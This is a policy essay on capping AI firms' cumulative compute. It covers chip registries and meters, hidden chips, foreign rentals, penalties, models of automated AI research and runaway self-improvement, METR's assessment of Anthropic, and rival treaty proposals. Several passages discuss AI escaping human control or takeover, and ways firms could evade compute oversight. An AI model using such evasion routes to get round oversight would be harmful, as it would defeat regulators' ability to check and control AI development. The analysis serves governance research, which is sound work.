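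A stricter regulator could count every hour that a chip exists against the firm's budget, unless an inspector has sealed the chip or cut its power. The regulator could then calculate the total from an accurate list of chips, without the firm's logs. Spare and broken chips would also use up the budget, but firms already pay for those when they buy them.

No public list of AI chips is accurate enough to audit a compute budget. Even the world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents is an estimate, and figures for single companies are less reliable. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so its estimates are often based on power capacity and spending. It describes many of the results as substantially uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs.

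The chip registry that Sastry and colleagues suggest would help, but it would have to include chips already in use. Smugglers have brought an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, which shows how many chips can change hands without an official record.

### Hidden chips

Suppose the baseline firm hides 1,000 chips, or 1 percent of its declared fleet, and runs them as hard as the rest. They do 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP a year, so after ten years they have done 1.6 × 10^26, a tenth of what the declared fleet does in a year. If an inspector then finds the chips, the regulator can restore compliance with a hardware limit the same day by removing them. To correct a running total of compute, it also has to work out how long and how hard they ran.

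The hidden chips add only 1 percent to a constant budget, however long they run, but if the budget is cut sixfold each year, they soon do more computation than the firm is legally allowed.

| Year | Allowance (FLOP) | Hidden chips' use (FLOP) | Hidden use as a share of the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1% |
| 2 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6% |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 36% |
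| 4 | 7.4 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 216% |

When nobody can establish what the chips did, the regulator could assume they had run at top speed since they left the factory and count that compute against the firm's budget. For 1,000 four-year-old chips, that would be about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. American power stations already face a milder version of this rule. When a monitor in a station's chimney fails, the station must fill the gap with an estimate that gets higher the less reliable the monitor has been. Both rules put firms with poor records at a disadvantage.

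### Meters in the chips

A meter inside each chip would suit a running total better than inspections, because it would keep counting between visits. It could record how many hours the chip had run, how many operations it had done and when, and sign the record with a secret key unique to that chip. An auditor could then tell which chip the record came from and whether anyone had altered it. The meter would not record what the computation was for, so a regulator that exempted customer service or safety research would still need the company's logs.

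Data-centre chips already report their activity and power use to their operators, but the operators control the software that collects the reports. A meter that a regulator could rely on would have to resist tampering by its owner for years. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that some compute policies were in pilot use while others needed fundamental research.

An alternative is to add monitoring equipment around existing chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that operators could in principle build from off-the-shelf parts. Guards, access controls and inspections would ensure that the equipment was installed correctly, so the rival parties wouldn't have to agree on a chip they all trusted. Confidential data would stay inside the facility. However, every site would need physical security, which is reasonable for a few dozen large data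 centres but much harder for thousands of small ones.

Meters in new chips would take years to cover most of the world's compute. If the world's capacity doubled every year and every new chip had a meter from now on, unmetered chips would make up half of capacity after one year and an eighth after three. But today's 20 million H100-equivalents would stay in use until they wore out, and better software would make them more useful in the meantime.

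### The opening balance

The regulator must also decide whether to count compute that firms used before the budget began against their allowances. Models and methods from those years still exist, which is a reason to count it. But the firms broke no rule by using it, and few kept logs that would pass an audit. Today's software could also repeat much of that work with little compute.

Rapid growth makes errors in older figures less important. Anthropic's compute spending was $433 million in 2023 and grows about fourfold a year (You). If a firm's spending has always grown at that rate, the latest year accounts for three quarters of its total spending, and the latest two years for 94 percent. A 50 percent error in the figures for all earlier years would change the total by only 3 percent.

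Financial accounts are the best starting point for an estimate. At $2 per H100-hour and the fixed rate of 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, Anthropic's 2023 spending would have bought about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. At $4 per hour, it would have bought half as much. Either amount is less than 5 percent of what Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 would have bought at $2 per hour.

For recent years the price matters far more, and it is usually confidential. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that Anthropic's IPO filing gives largely audited accounts but not the amount it pays each cloud provider. The company also hadn't filed its contracts for buying compute, which a regulator would need to set an opening balance.

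Outsiders can measure less when a company publishes no accounts. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's chips from yearly figures for electrical power and the chips Nvidia was selling at the time. It puts the compute cost of Hailuo 02, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, at between $5 million and $51 million, even though the model accounts for about 40 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of MiniMax's training compute in 2025. A company billed on the basis of a tenfold range would appeal the charge.

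It would be simplest to count only the compute used from the day the government announces the budget. If the count started a year later, a firm whose compute use quadruples every year could use three times as much in the uncounted year as in its whole previous history.

The opening balance can also give firms a reason to misreport their past compute. A firm will want to understate it if the regulator deducts it from the budget, and to overstate it if the regulator bases allowances on it. Using the same audited figure for both purposes would weaken each incentive.

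### Compute rented abroad

If a budget counts computing time against whoever orders it, each rented hour should appear in both the customer's log and the cloud company's invoices. Auditors can compare the two, much as tax officials compare buyers' and sellers' records for value-added tax. Sastry and colleagues suggest mandatory reports from cloud companies, which would give a regulator the companies' side of each transaction.

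A cloud company in a country outside the scheme has no duty to report, so the auditor has to trace the AI firm's payments. If the baseline firm rents 60,000 of its chips abroad at $2 an hour, it pays about $1 billion a year, which would be hard for its accountants to overlook. Secretly renting 1,000 extra chips would cost $17.5 million a year, about 1 percent of the firm's chip costs, and a subsidiary or a friendly supplier could pay for them. Dean and Larsen count outside compute among the problems that worry them most. They recommend that each disclosure state explicitly that the company isn't using outside compute to get around the rules.

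Sales through other companies complicate the records further. More than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. When a customer uses Claude through one of them, the cloud company may operate the chips and keep the logs. If the budget counts compute used to serve customers, the regulator needs those logs as well as Anthropic's.

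### Penalties for overspending

In Europe's carbon market, a company that hands in too few allowances pays €100 for each missing tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the missing allowances the following year. That debt protects the cap more than the fine does, but it doesn't work on a firm that has used up a lifetime compute budget, because the firm has no future allowances to hand in. Canada avoided a similar penalty by leaving the Kyoto Protocol.

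The fine alone would therefore have to deter firms, and it would have to be large. Suppose a firm can earn $300 million from an extra 10^26 FLOP, as the best firm did in the trading example, and that auditors catch one overrun in three. Cheating pays unless the fine exceeds $900 million, or $9 per 10^18 FLOP, which is 18 times the assumed auction price. If auditors caught nine overruns in ten, a fine of about $333 million would be enough.

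Large fines can also make up for some weaknesses in auditing. Lifland and colleagues suggest that if a government is willing to impose harsh penalties, interviews with whistleblowers and legal protection for them might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute. They would still prefer auditors with extensive access. Interviews are especially useful for a running total because employees remember large training runs from before metering began.

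A regulator that fined honest mistakes this heavily would encourage firms to hide them. It could let firms that promptly reported their own overruns buy the missing allowances from a reserve, and fine only the overruns that auditors or whistleblowers discovered. A firm near bankruptcy might ignore even a $900 million fine, so the law would also need to hold the people who signed the disclosures personally liable. American executives who knowingly certify false financial reports can already go to prison, which is one reason to put compute totals in the same filings.

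## Checking whether automated research can outgrow the total

All the schedules so far took the rate of software progress as given, except the one based on Tadepalli's formula, which held research labour constant. But AI systems do a growing share of the research, and better software lets the same chips run more of them. If each improvement speeds up the search for the next one, a fixed total of compute might not limit how good the software becomes.

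### The standard model

Economists often describe the growth of knowledge with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. The speed at which software improves depends on how much research is under way and on how good the software already is:

dA/dt = k × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the software factor, which starts at 1. R is research effort, and k converts effort into progress. The exponent λ (lambda) captures losses from working in parallel. If λ is 1, four times the effort gives four times the progress, and if it is 0.5, four times the effort gives twice the progress. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find. Once software is four times as good, the same effort produces half the original percentage growth if β is 0.5, a quarter if β is 1 and an eighth if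 β is 1.5.

Whether a compute budget limits A depends mainly on β and on what research effort consists of. If thinking is scarce, AI systems can supply more of it as software improves, but if experiments are scarce, more thinking doesn't help.

### When AI systems do the research

Suppose AI systems can do everything that human researchers do, and let c be the compute a firm uses per year. Better software lets the same chips do more research work, so R = A × c. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate this loop with compute held constant. If λ is 1, the equation becomes dA/dt = k × c × A^(2−β), and adding up over time gives

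(A^(β−1) − 1) ÷ (β − 1) = k × B

where B is all the compute the firm has used since the start. (If β is exactly 1, A = e^(kB).) The dates have dropped out, so a firm that uses B in one year ends up with the same software as one that takes ten years. This is the closest that compute comes to behaving like carbon dioxide.

The match holds only if ideas get harder fast enough. If kB = 2 and β = 1.5, then A^0.5 = 2 and A = 4, so the budget limits the firm to software four times as good as it was at the start. If β is 0.5 instead, the formula gives A^(−0.5) = 0, which no finite A satisfies. With that β, software becomes four times as good at kB = 1, 16 times at 1.5 and 400 times at 1.9, and it improves without limit as kB approaches 2. Real software can't improve forever, but the limit would have to come from some physical or practical obstacle rather than the budget.

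A budget does not have to be large to reach this point. When AI takes over the research, k × c is the yearly growth rate of software. If software is improving sixfold a year then, k × c is ln 6, or about 1.8, and a budget with kB = 2 equals about 13 months of compute at the firm's present rate. The lifetime total calculated earlier for sixfold progress was 1.2 times the first year's allowance, which makes kB about 2.15. So with β at 0.5, a budget designed to hold effective compute level would contain enough compute for runaway progress if the firm put all of it into research.

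A firm benefits from better software only if it has compute left to run it on. If β is 1.5 and kB is 2, a firm gets the most effective compute for one large run by putting a third of its budget into research. Its software becomes 1.8 times as good, so the remaining two thirds of the budget do 19 percent more work than the whole budget would have done without research. If β is 0.5 instead, the firm can put 95 percent into research, and the remaining 5 percent does 20 times as much work as the whole budget would have done with the original software.

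### When experiments set the pace

Researchers also have to test their ideas, often on models nearly as large as the best ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that better software doesn't increase the number of such tests a firm can run. It improves the leading model and the test model in the same proportion, so a test that keeps up with the leading model takes the same share of the firm's compute as before. If these tests are the bottleneck and the size of training runs stays constant, research effort is simply R = c, and with λ = 1

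A = (1 + β × k × B)^(1/β)

This is finite for any positive β. A negative β would mean ideas get easier to find as software improves, so a constant number of human researchers could produce runaway progress on their own. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

The table shows how good software can become in each case, as a multiple of its starting quality, if the firm puts the whole budget into research.

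| What limits research | kB = 1 | kB = 2 | kB = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, done by AI, β = 0.5 | 4 | no limit | no limit |
| Thinking, done by AI, β = 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 |
| Thinking, done by AI, β = 1.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 9 |
| Experiments, β = 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 9 |
| Experiments, β = 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Experiments, β = 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

Two rows are identical because AI that does all the research has the same effect in the equation as lowering β by 1.

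### Spreading research over time

Teams working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is probably below 1, and timing then matters again. Research input is the sum of c^λ over the years. If a firm spreads the same total compute over four times as many years, it uses a quarter as much each year. With λ at 0.5, each year contributes half as much research input, but there are four times as many years, so the total doubles. Spreading the compute over a hundred times as many years would raise research input tenfold.

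A lifetime total with no end date therefore sets no firm limit on software when λ is below 1, even if experiments are the bottleneck. Progress would be slow, which gives society time to adapt, but it would continue. Shrinking the yearly issue of allowances, as described earlier, does set a limit. If the issue falls sixfold each year, the sum of c^0.5 over all future years is only 1.7 times the first year's figure, and depreciation stops firms from spreading their allowances over more years.

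### Evidence on returns to research

If AI does all the research, progress runs away whenever λ ÷ β, which researchers call the return to research, or r, exceeds 1. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Ho and Whitfill found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. With λ at 1, β would be 0.83 for the lowest estimate and 0.53 for the highest, and progress would run away at a kB of 6 and 2.1 respectively. If software starts out improving sixfold a year, those kB values correspond to 3.3 and 1.2 years of present compute.

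Those estimates rest on thin data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, and they call for targeted experiments. Cunningham and colleagues get an r of about 1, right at the threshold, because they assume that software efficiency and research inputs both tripled each year. They had to guess the growth in inputs, since laboratories don't publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labour.

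The assumption that R = A × c may also be too cautious, because it includes only the extra AI researchers that can run on the same compute when software improves. Better methods also produce more capable models, which each do more work. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that doubling software efficiency lets a fixed amount of compute do about two to four times as much research labour. At the upper end of that range, progress could keep accelerating even if r were only a little above a half.

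However, the assumption requires AI to be able to do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as making AI research more efficient and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. While some of those tasks remain, they limit progress on the rest. The model leaves out bottlenecks in training and experiments, so it can't show whether a budget would bind.

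AI still does many tasks badly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested models on AI research, including work that takes judgment, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

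If AI is better at improving some parts of software than others, progress could speed up briefly and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues consider software with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part starts out using half the compute and AI cuts one part's use to almost nothing, overall efficiency no more than doubles. Some parts also have a fixed limit, such as the low-level code that tells a chip how to do its arithmetic. If that code already reaches half of the chip's top speed, its speed can at most double.

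Cunningham and colleagues also calculate that, for AI to speed up its own development with human labour and compute held constant, each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers estimated that a newer Claude model made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is too high, but even that works out to only 9 percent a point. They expect the percentage to keep rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

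### Can research labour replace compute?

If AI supplies almost unlimited research labour, the pace of progress depends on whether that labour can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which here is the percentage by which firms increase their compute per researcher when researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. Above 1, labour and compute can replace each other fairly easily, and the case for runaway progress depends on r. Below 1, scarce compute eventually limits progress, however much labour is available.

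Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 when they measured research compute in FLOP and −0.10 when they measured it by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

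The estimates differ because the price of a FLOP fell sharply relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages as leading models grew. Firms spent more and more on compute relative to staff. That looks like firms replacing labour with compute if compute is priced per FLOP, but like firms paying for something labour can't replace if it is priced per experiment.

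The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Josh You later estimated that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. The size of the ratio between research and training compute doesn't affect the estimates, but a change in it over time would, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could then be badly wrong.

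In a middle case, labour and compute each contribute a fixed share. Tadepalli's formula gives labour a weight of 0.55. If AI does all the labour and better software only adds more AI researchers, r must then exceed about 1.8 for progress to run away. Ho and Whitfill's range just reaches that threshold. With equal weights, r would have to exceed 2, which is above the whole range.

A compute budget might weaken the experiment bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu measure experiments relative to the size of the leading models, so a firm that makes its training runs ten times smaller can do ten times as many near-frontier experiments with the same research compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also treats experiments growing along with frontier runs as the main way that compute could prevent runaway progress. Under a shrinking budget, those runs would stop growing.

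The firm might then run into a different limit. As Davidson described, some software gains depend on large runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and others that pre-training methods improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They give an extreme example in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of software and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better software adds nothing until T grows, and a compute budget would be a very effective limit. But they also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Firms on a fixed budget would have strong reason to look for methods that work in small runs.

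### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on automated research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data.

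The team estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

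*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates what this implies for research labour. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so if software alone doubled the pace, software progress must have become perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown four- to ninefold. Cotra's rough estimate is tenfold, because ideas have also become harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

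Cunningham and colleagues calculated a threshold gain of 15 percent a point, which compounds to about ninefold over 16 points. The twelvefold gain is larger, but Anthropic's newest internal models are probably more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain needed is probably more than ninefold. Engineers' reports also overstate the gain for research as a whole, because labour is only one of its inputs.

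Extra AI labour seems to have sped up progress, but this does not show that experiments aren't a tight bottleneck, because Anthropic's research compute was also growing quickly. Tadepalli argues that this growth explains much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different quantity from research compute. The distinction matters for a budget because a binding total would stop research compute from growing.

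The public can't check which explanation is right, because Anthropic redacted the relevant evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which a regulator would need to estimate β and the role of experiments. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that conclusion but notes that the analysis behind it is missing. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

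A regulator that relied on firms to announce when AI had begun to drive their research might find out late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

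### Why internal inference has to count

A budget that counts training and experiments but exempts internal inference leaves out the compute that automated researchers run on. In the model where AI does all the research, neither c nor B would then have a limit.

This exemption is becoming more valuable. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI has also said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously made several improvements to the efficiency of the company's inference. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that AI labour would need to account for about half of research spending or more before progress could sustain itself. The exemption would let firms approach that share without using any allowances.

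Take the baseline firm in the second year of sixfold cuts, when it has to idle about 83,000 of its 100,000 chips. Suppose AI does all its research labour and ran on 8,000 chips before the cuts, the share of compute that Anthropic's July figures suggest. If internal inference is exempt, the firm can move the idle chips to that work and have about ten times as much AI labour. Tadepalli's formula then gives

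10^0.55 × (1/6)^0.45 ≈ 1.6

so software progress is 60 percent faster than before the cuts, and software becomes 17 times as good in a year instead of six times. If internal inference counts and the firm cuts labour and experiments alike to a sixth, progress falls to a sixth of its former speed, and software improves by only about a third. Neither figure includes the extra work that agents do as their own software improves during the year.

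Counting every use of compute also breaks a second feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues describe how better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips to train models and run experiments and AI researchers, and these improve AI further. A firm with a binding budget can't use the extra chips, however much it earns. If internal inference were exempt, the firm could put the revenue back into research.

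Counting only internal inference against the budget would be just as risky, since the firm could then run unlimited experiments. Nobody yet knows which of the two inputs limits progress more, so the safe rule is to count both. The budget should also cover agents that do AI research for outside customers. Otherwise a firm could set up a friendly company to hire its agents and record the research as customer use.

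### Methods that other people discover

A compute budget doesn't stop a firm from using methods that other firms publish. Suppose β is 0.5, AI does the research and each of ten firms has a budget with a kB of 0.3. A firm working alone could make its software about 1.4 times as good. If all ten publish all their findings and never duplicate each other's work, they share a kB of 3, which is past the point where progress runs away. The total that matters is therefore the compute of everyone who shares methods, including firms and countries that have no budget.

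Secrecy keeps the totals separate, so a regulator has another reason to keep confidential the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from the METR assessment.

Discoveries made outside the scheme also make saved allowances more useful, so the depreciation rate has to reflect all progress, including progress at laboratories whose compute the regulator can't count.

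## Comparing a total with limits on single runs and on hardware

Software progress weakens every limit written in FLOP or chips, so it is not in itself a reason to prefer limits on single runs or on hardware to a cumulative budget. The choice between them should depend on how fast each kind of limit weakens and which activities it restricts in the meantime.

### What the rival proposals would restrict

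The simplest per-run limit is the main provision of a draft treaty, which would ban developing any AI system above an agreed compute threshold. Governments that joined would also test emergency plans, protect whistleblowers and negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the ban.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit worried mainly about AI escaping human control, proposed a stricter version. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a threshold the baseline firm's fleet could reach in under six hours. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to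 be kept at a monitored site, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

At 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per H100-hour, 16 chips take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24, so a group that stays under the chip limit can hardly do a banned run. But if software improves sixfold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in three years will achieve as much as one of 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP today, which is more than most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that moves AI towards superintelligence or undermines the monitoring. They think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Intelligence services could watch these people, interviewers could question them, and inspectors could check that the permitted medium-sized runs use only approved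 methods. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement would exempt narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, proposes that governments cap the compute that goes into any AI model's output at 10^27 FLOP and also cap the speed of any system at 10^20 FLOP per second. He chose numerical caps because rival powers need rules they can check each other's compliance with, and because a handful of companies control the supply of chips. The caps are a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and he relies on licensing and strict legal liability for developers to govern less extreme systems.

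Aguirre's counting rule, in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, resembles a compute budget more than an ordinary per-run limit does. It counts every computation that could have changed an output, including data preparation and the training of any larger model that supplied training material. It excludes trial models that people discard, and it stops counting wherever a person has significantly changed the input. This gives a running total for a model's ancestry, whereas a compute budget keeps one for each holder. AI agents that kept training their own successors without human help would keep adding to one tally. If they used the baseline firm's whole fleet, they would reach 10^27 FLOP in about seven and a half months. The speed limit wouldn't affect them, since the fleet does only 5 × 10^19 FLOP per second. The firm could also slow the tally cheaply by having its staff pick among trials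 or rewrite some of the inputs.

Aguirre concedes that better algorithms may require a lower cap, or may make the amount of computation largely irrelevant. This has partly happened already, since most of the year's Claude models used a tenth or less of the computation his cap would allow.

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, relies mainly on controlling hardware. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Companies need tradable permits to build compute. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of the plan, describes the other rules. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with their governments and accept inspections. The chips would eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China halt them. All companies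 would work under the same compute ceiling and publish their research, and other countries would receive a share of compute for joining. The scenario forecasts that in 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leader's compute.

Published research would help any regulator who sets limits in FLOP, because everyone would have roughly the same software factor, which anyone could estimate. It would also give the best methods to anyone with hidden chips.

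Dean and Larsen would cap the share of chips that companies use for capabilities work at 15 percent, without limiting the total number of chips. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use the year to set up a more durable arrangement, such as AI 2040's plan or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement.

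A cap on the share of compute that a firm uses for capabilities work won't keep the amount down for long if the firm's total compute keeps growing. Suppose the baseline firm has to cut that share from 66 percent to 15 percent. If its fleet grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's compute spending does, then after 13 months it can use as much compute for capabilities work as it did before the cut.

### The largest model after three years

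Suppose the baseline firm runs its 100,000 H100-equivalents at half of top speed for three years while software improves sixfold a year. One FLOP would then do as much as 216 do today. The table shows the largest model the firm could train at the end of that period under each rule.

| Rule | Largest run (FLOP) | Same run in today's terms (FLOP) | Assumption that drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
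| Per-run limit of 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^28 | The limit stays fixed while software improves |
| Hardware limit of 100,000 chips | 1.6 × 10^27 | 3.5 × 10^29 | One run takes the whole fleet for a year |
| 15 percent cap on capabilities work | 2.4 × 10^26 | 5.1 × 10^28 | One run takes the whole year's share, and the fleet doesn't grow |
| Lifetime total of 10^27, savings keep their value | 1 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^29 | The firm saves everything and gets better software from others |
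| Lifetime total of 10^27, savings depreciate fully | 4.6 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^27 | The regulator knows how fast software improves |

The per-run result depends only on the rate of software progress. In today's terms, it would be 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP with threefold progress a year and 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 13-fold progress.

The hardware result depends heavily on the length of the run. A 90-day run would use 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, equal to 8.4 × 10^28 FLOP today. Developers could also train larger models on the chips they already own. A firm whose largest run takes 10^26 FLOP could do a run sixteen times larger on the baseline fleet. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, laboratories could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years, even if their total compute grew more slowly, by using a larger fraction of it for training.

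The fourth line describes a firm that does no computing for three years. It can benefit from 216-fold better software only if others publish that software or the firm copies it. A firm that has to do its own research gains much less. Suppose it spends half of its total on three years of research and keeps the other half for one final run. Its research compute falls to about a sixth of the 66 percent it used before. By Tadepalli's formula, with the same staff, its software improves about elevenfold over the three years, so the final run is equivalent to 5 × 10^27 FLOP with today's software. That is a fortieth of what the firm that waits gets and a quarter of what the per-run limit allows. A lifetime total therefore restrains a leader that invents its own methods far more than it restrains a follower.

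Other limits would slow research too, so the fixed sixfold rate exaggerates all these results to some degree. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI can complete and ties software progress to compute growth, so halving compute growth also halves the growth in task length. A simulation on LessWrong, *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, assumes that a project can keep adding to one model without ever restarting training from nothing. Since some new abilities may need a fresh start, the post predicts that a real tenfold cut would cause somewhat more delay than the simulation shows. Starting again would set a firm back especially far under a lifetime total, because the firm can't recover the allowances it used on the abandoned model.

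Depreciation produces most of the last line's large advantage over the rest of the table, and a regulator can adjust other limits as well. A per-run limit that fell sixfold a year would hold the largest model at 10^26 FLOP in today's terms, a tenth of what the depreciating total allows, and would not require a lifetime record. Aguirre's international agency could lower its cap for this reason. A hardware limit is harder to lower that fast, because owners would have to switch off five of every six working chips each year.

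Even compared with a fixed per-run limit, the depreciating total is the looser rule for the first 15 months. A firm can use all 10^27 FLOP with the software available on the first day, while the per-run limit allows only 10^26.

### Experiments and running copies

If a rule is meant to slow research or limit the number of AI agents at work, the largest model it allows is a poor measure of its effect. For a rough comparison, suppose an experiment takes 10^24 FLOP and one AI copy, running a model of 10^12 parameters at 50 tokens a second, uses about 10^14 FLOP per second. The next table assumes present software and the same fixed fleet. Each column assumes the firm devotes everything the rule allows to that one activity for three years.

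| Rule | Experiments in three years | AI copies running at once | AI copies doing AI research at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-run limit of 10^26 | 4,700 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Hardware limit of 100,000 chips | 4,700 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 15 percent cap on capabilities work | 710 | 500,000 | 75,000 |
| Lifetime total of 10^27 | 1,000 | 106,000 | 106,000 |

A per-run limit lets a firm run as many experiments as its chips can handle, and those experiments lead to better software, which weakens the limit. A limit on lifetime compute cuts the experiments by almost four fifths. The 15 percent cap cuts them further but doesn't limit the number of agents working for customers.

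The first two rows match only because the firm buys no chips. Under a per-run limit alone it could buy any number, and at fourfold annual growth it would have 64 times as many after three years. A hardware limit prevents that, but the number of agents could still rise. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If that gap persisted and firms could replace old chips with new ones of the same arithmetic speed, the 500,000 copies would become about 2.8 million after three years. To control the number of agents, a hardware limit would have to rate chips by how well they run models.

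Aguirre's speed limit is the only one of these proposals that would directly restrict how much AI runs at once, but its cap of 10^20 FLOP per second is generous. If each copy of a model needs 10^14 FLOP per second, one connected system could run a million copies.

### What inspectors would have to find

A hardware limit is the easiest to check, because inspectors can recount chips. A per-run limit is harder to check the lower the regulator sets it. A firm with 1,000 hidden H100s would need more than six years to do 10^26 FLOP, so a regulator enforcing that limit can ignore small caches for now. The same chips would pass 10^24 in 23 days. That is why the proposal by Scher and colleagues requires finding nearly every AI chip in the world, using supply-chain records, power consumption, surprise inspections, whistleblowers and spies. Any regulator who lowers a per-run limit to keep up with improving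 software will have to do the same.

Auditors of a per-run limit also have to decide what counts as one run. A firm could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, stop, and later continue with another 9 × 10^25. It could also use one model's output to train the next. Aguirre's ancestry rule closes both gaps in principle, but an auditor would need the history of every model and data set involved. A compute budget doesn't require auditors to define a run, but it does require unbroken records.

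A cap on the research share needs almost as much record-keeping as a budget, plus a judgement about the purpose of each job. Lifland and colleagues try to avoid that judgement for safety work by having companies publish the code and results of everything they run on the compute reserved for safety, with limited exceptions. A company that hid capabilities research there would pay for all of it but share the benefits with its competitors. But researchers may avoid testing their company's real models and code if they have to publish them.

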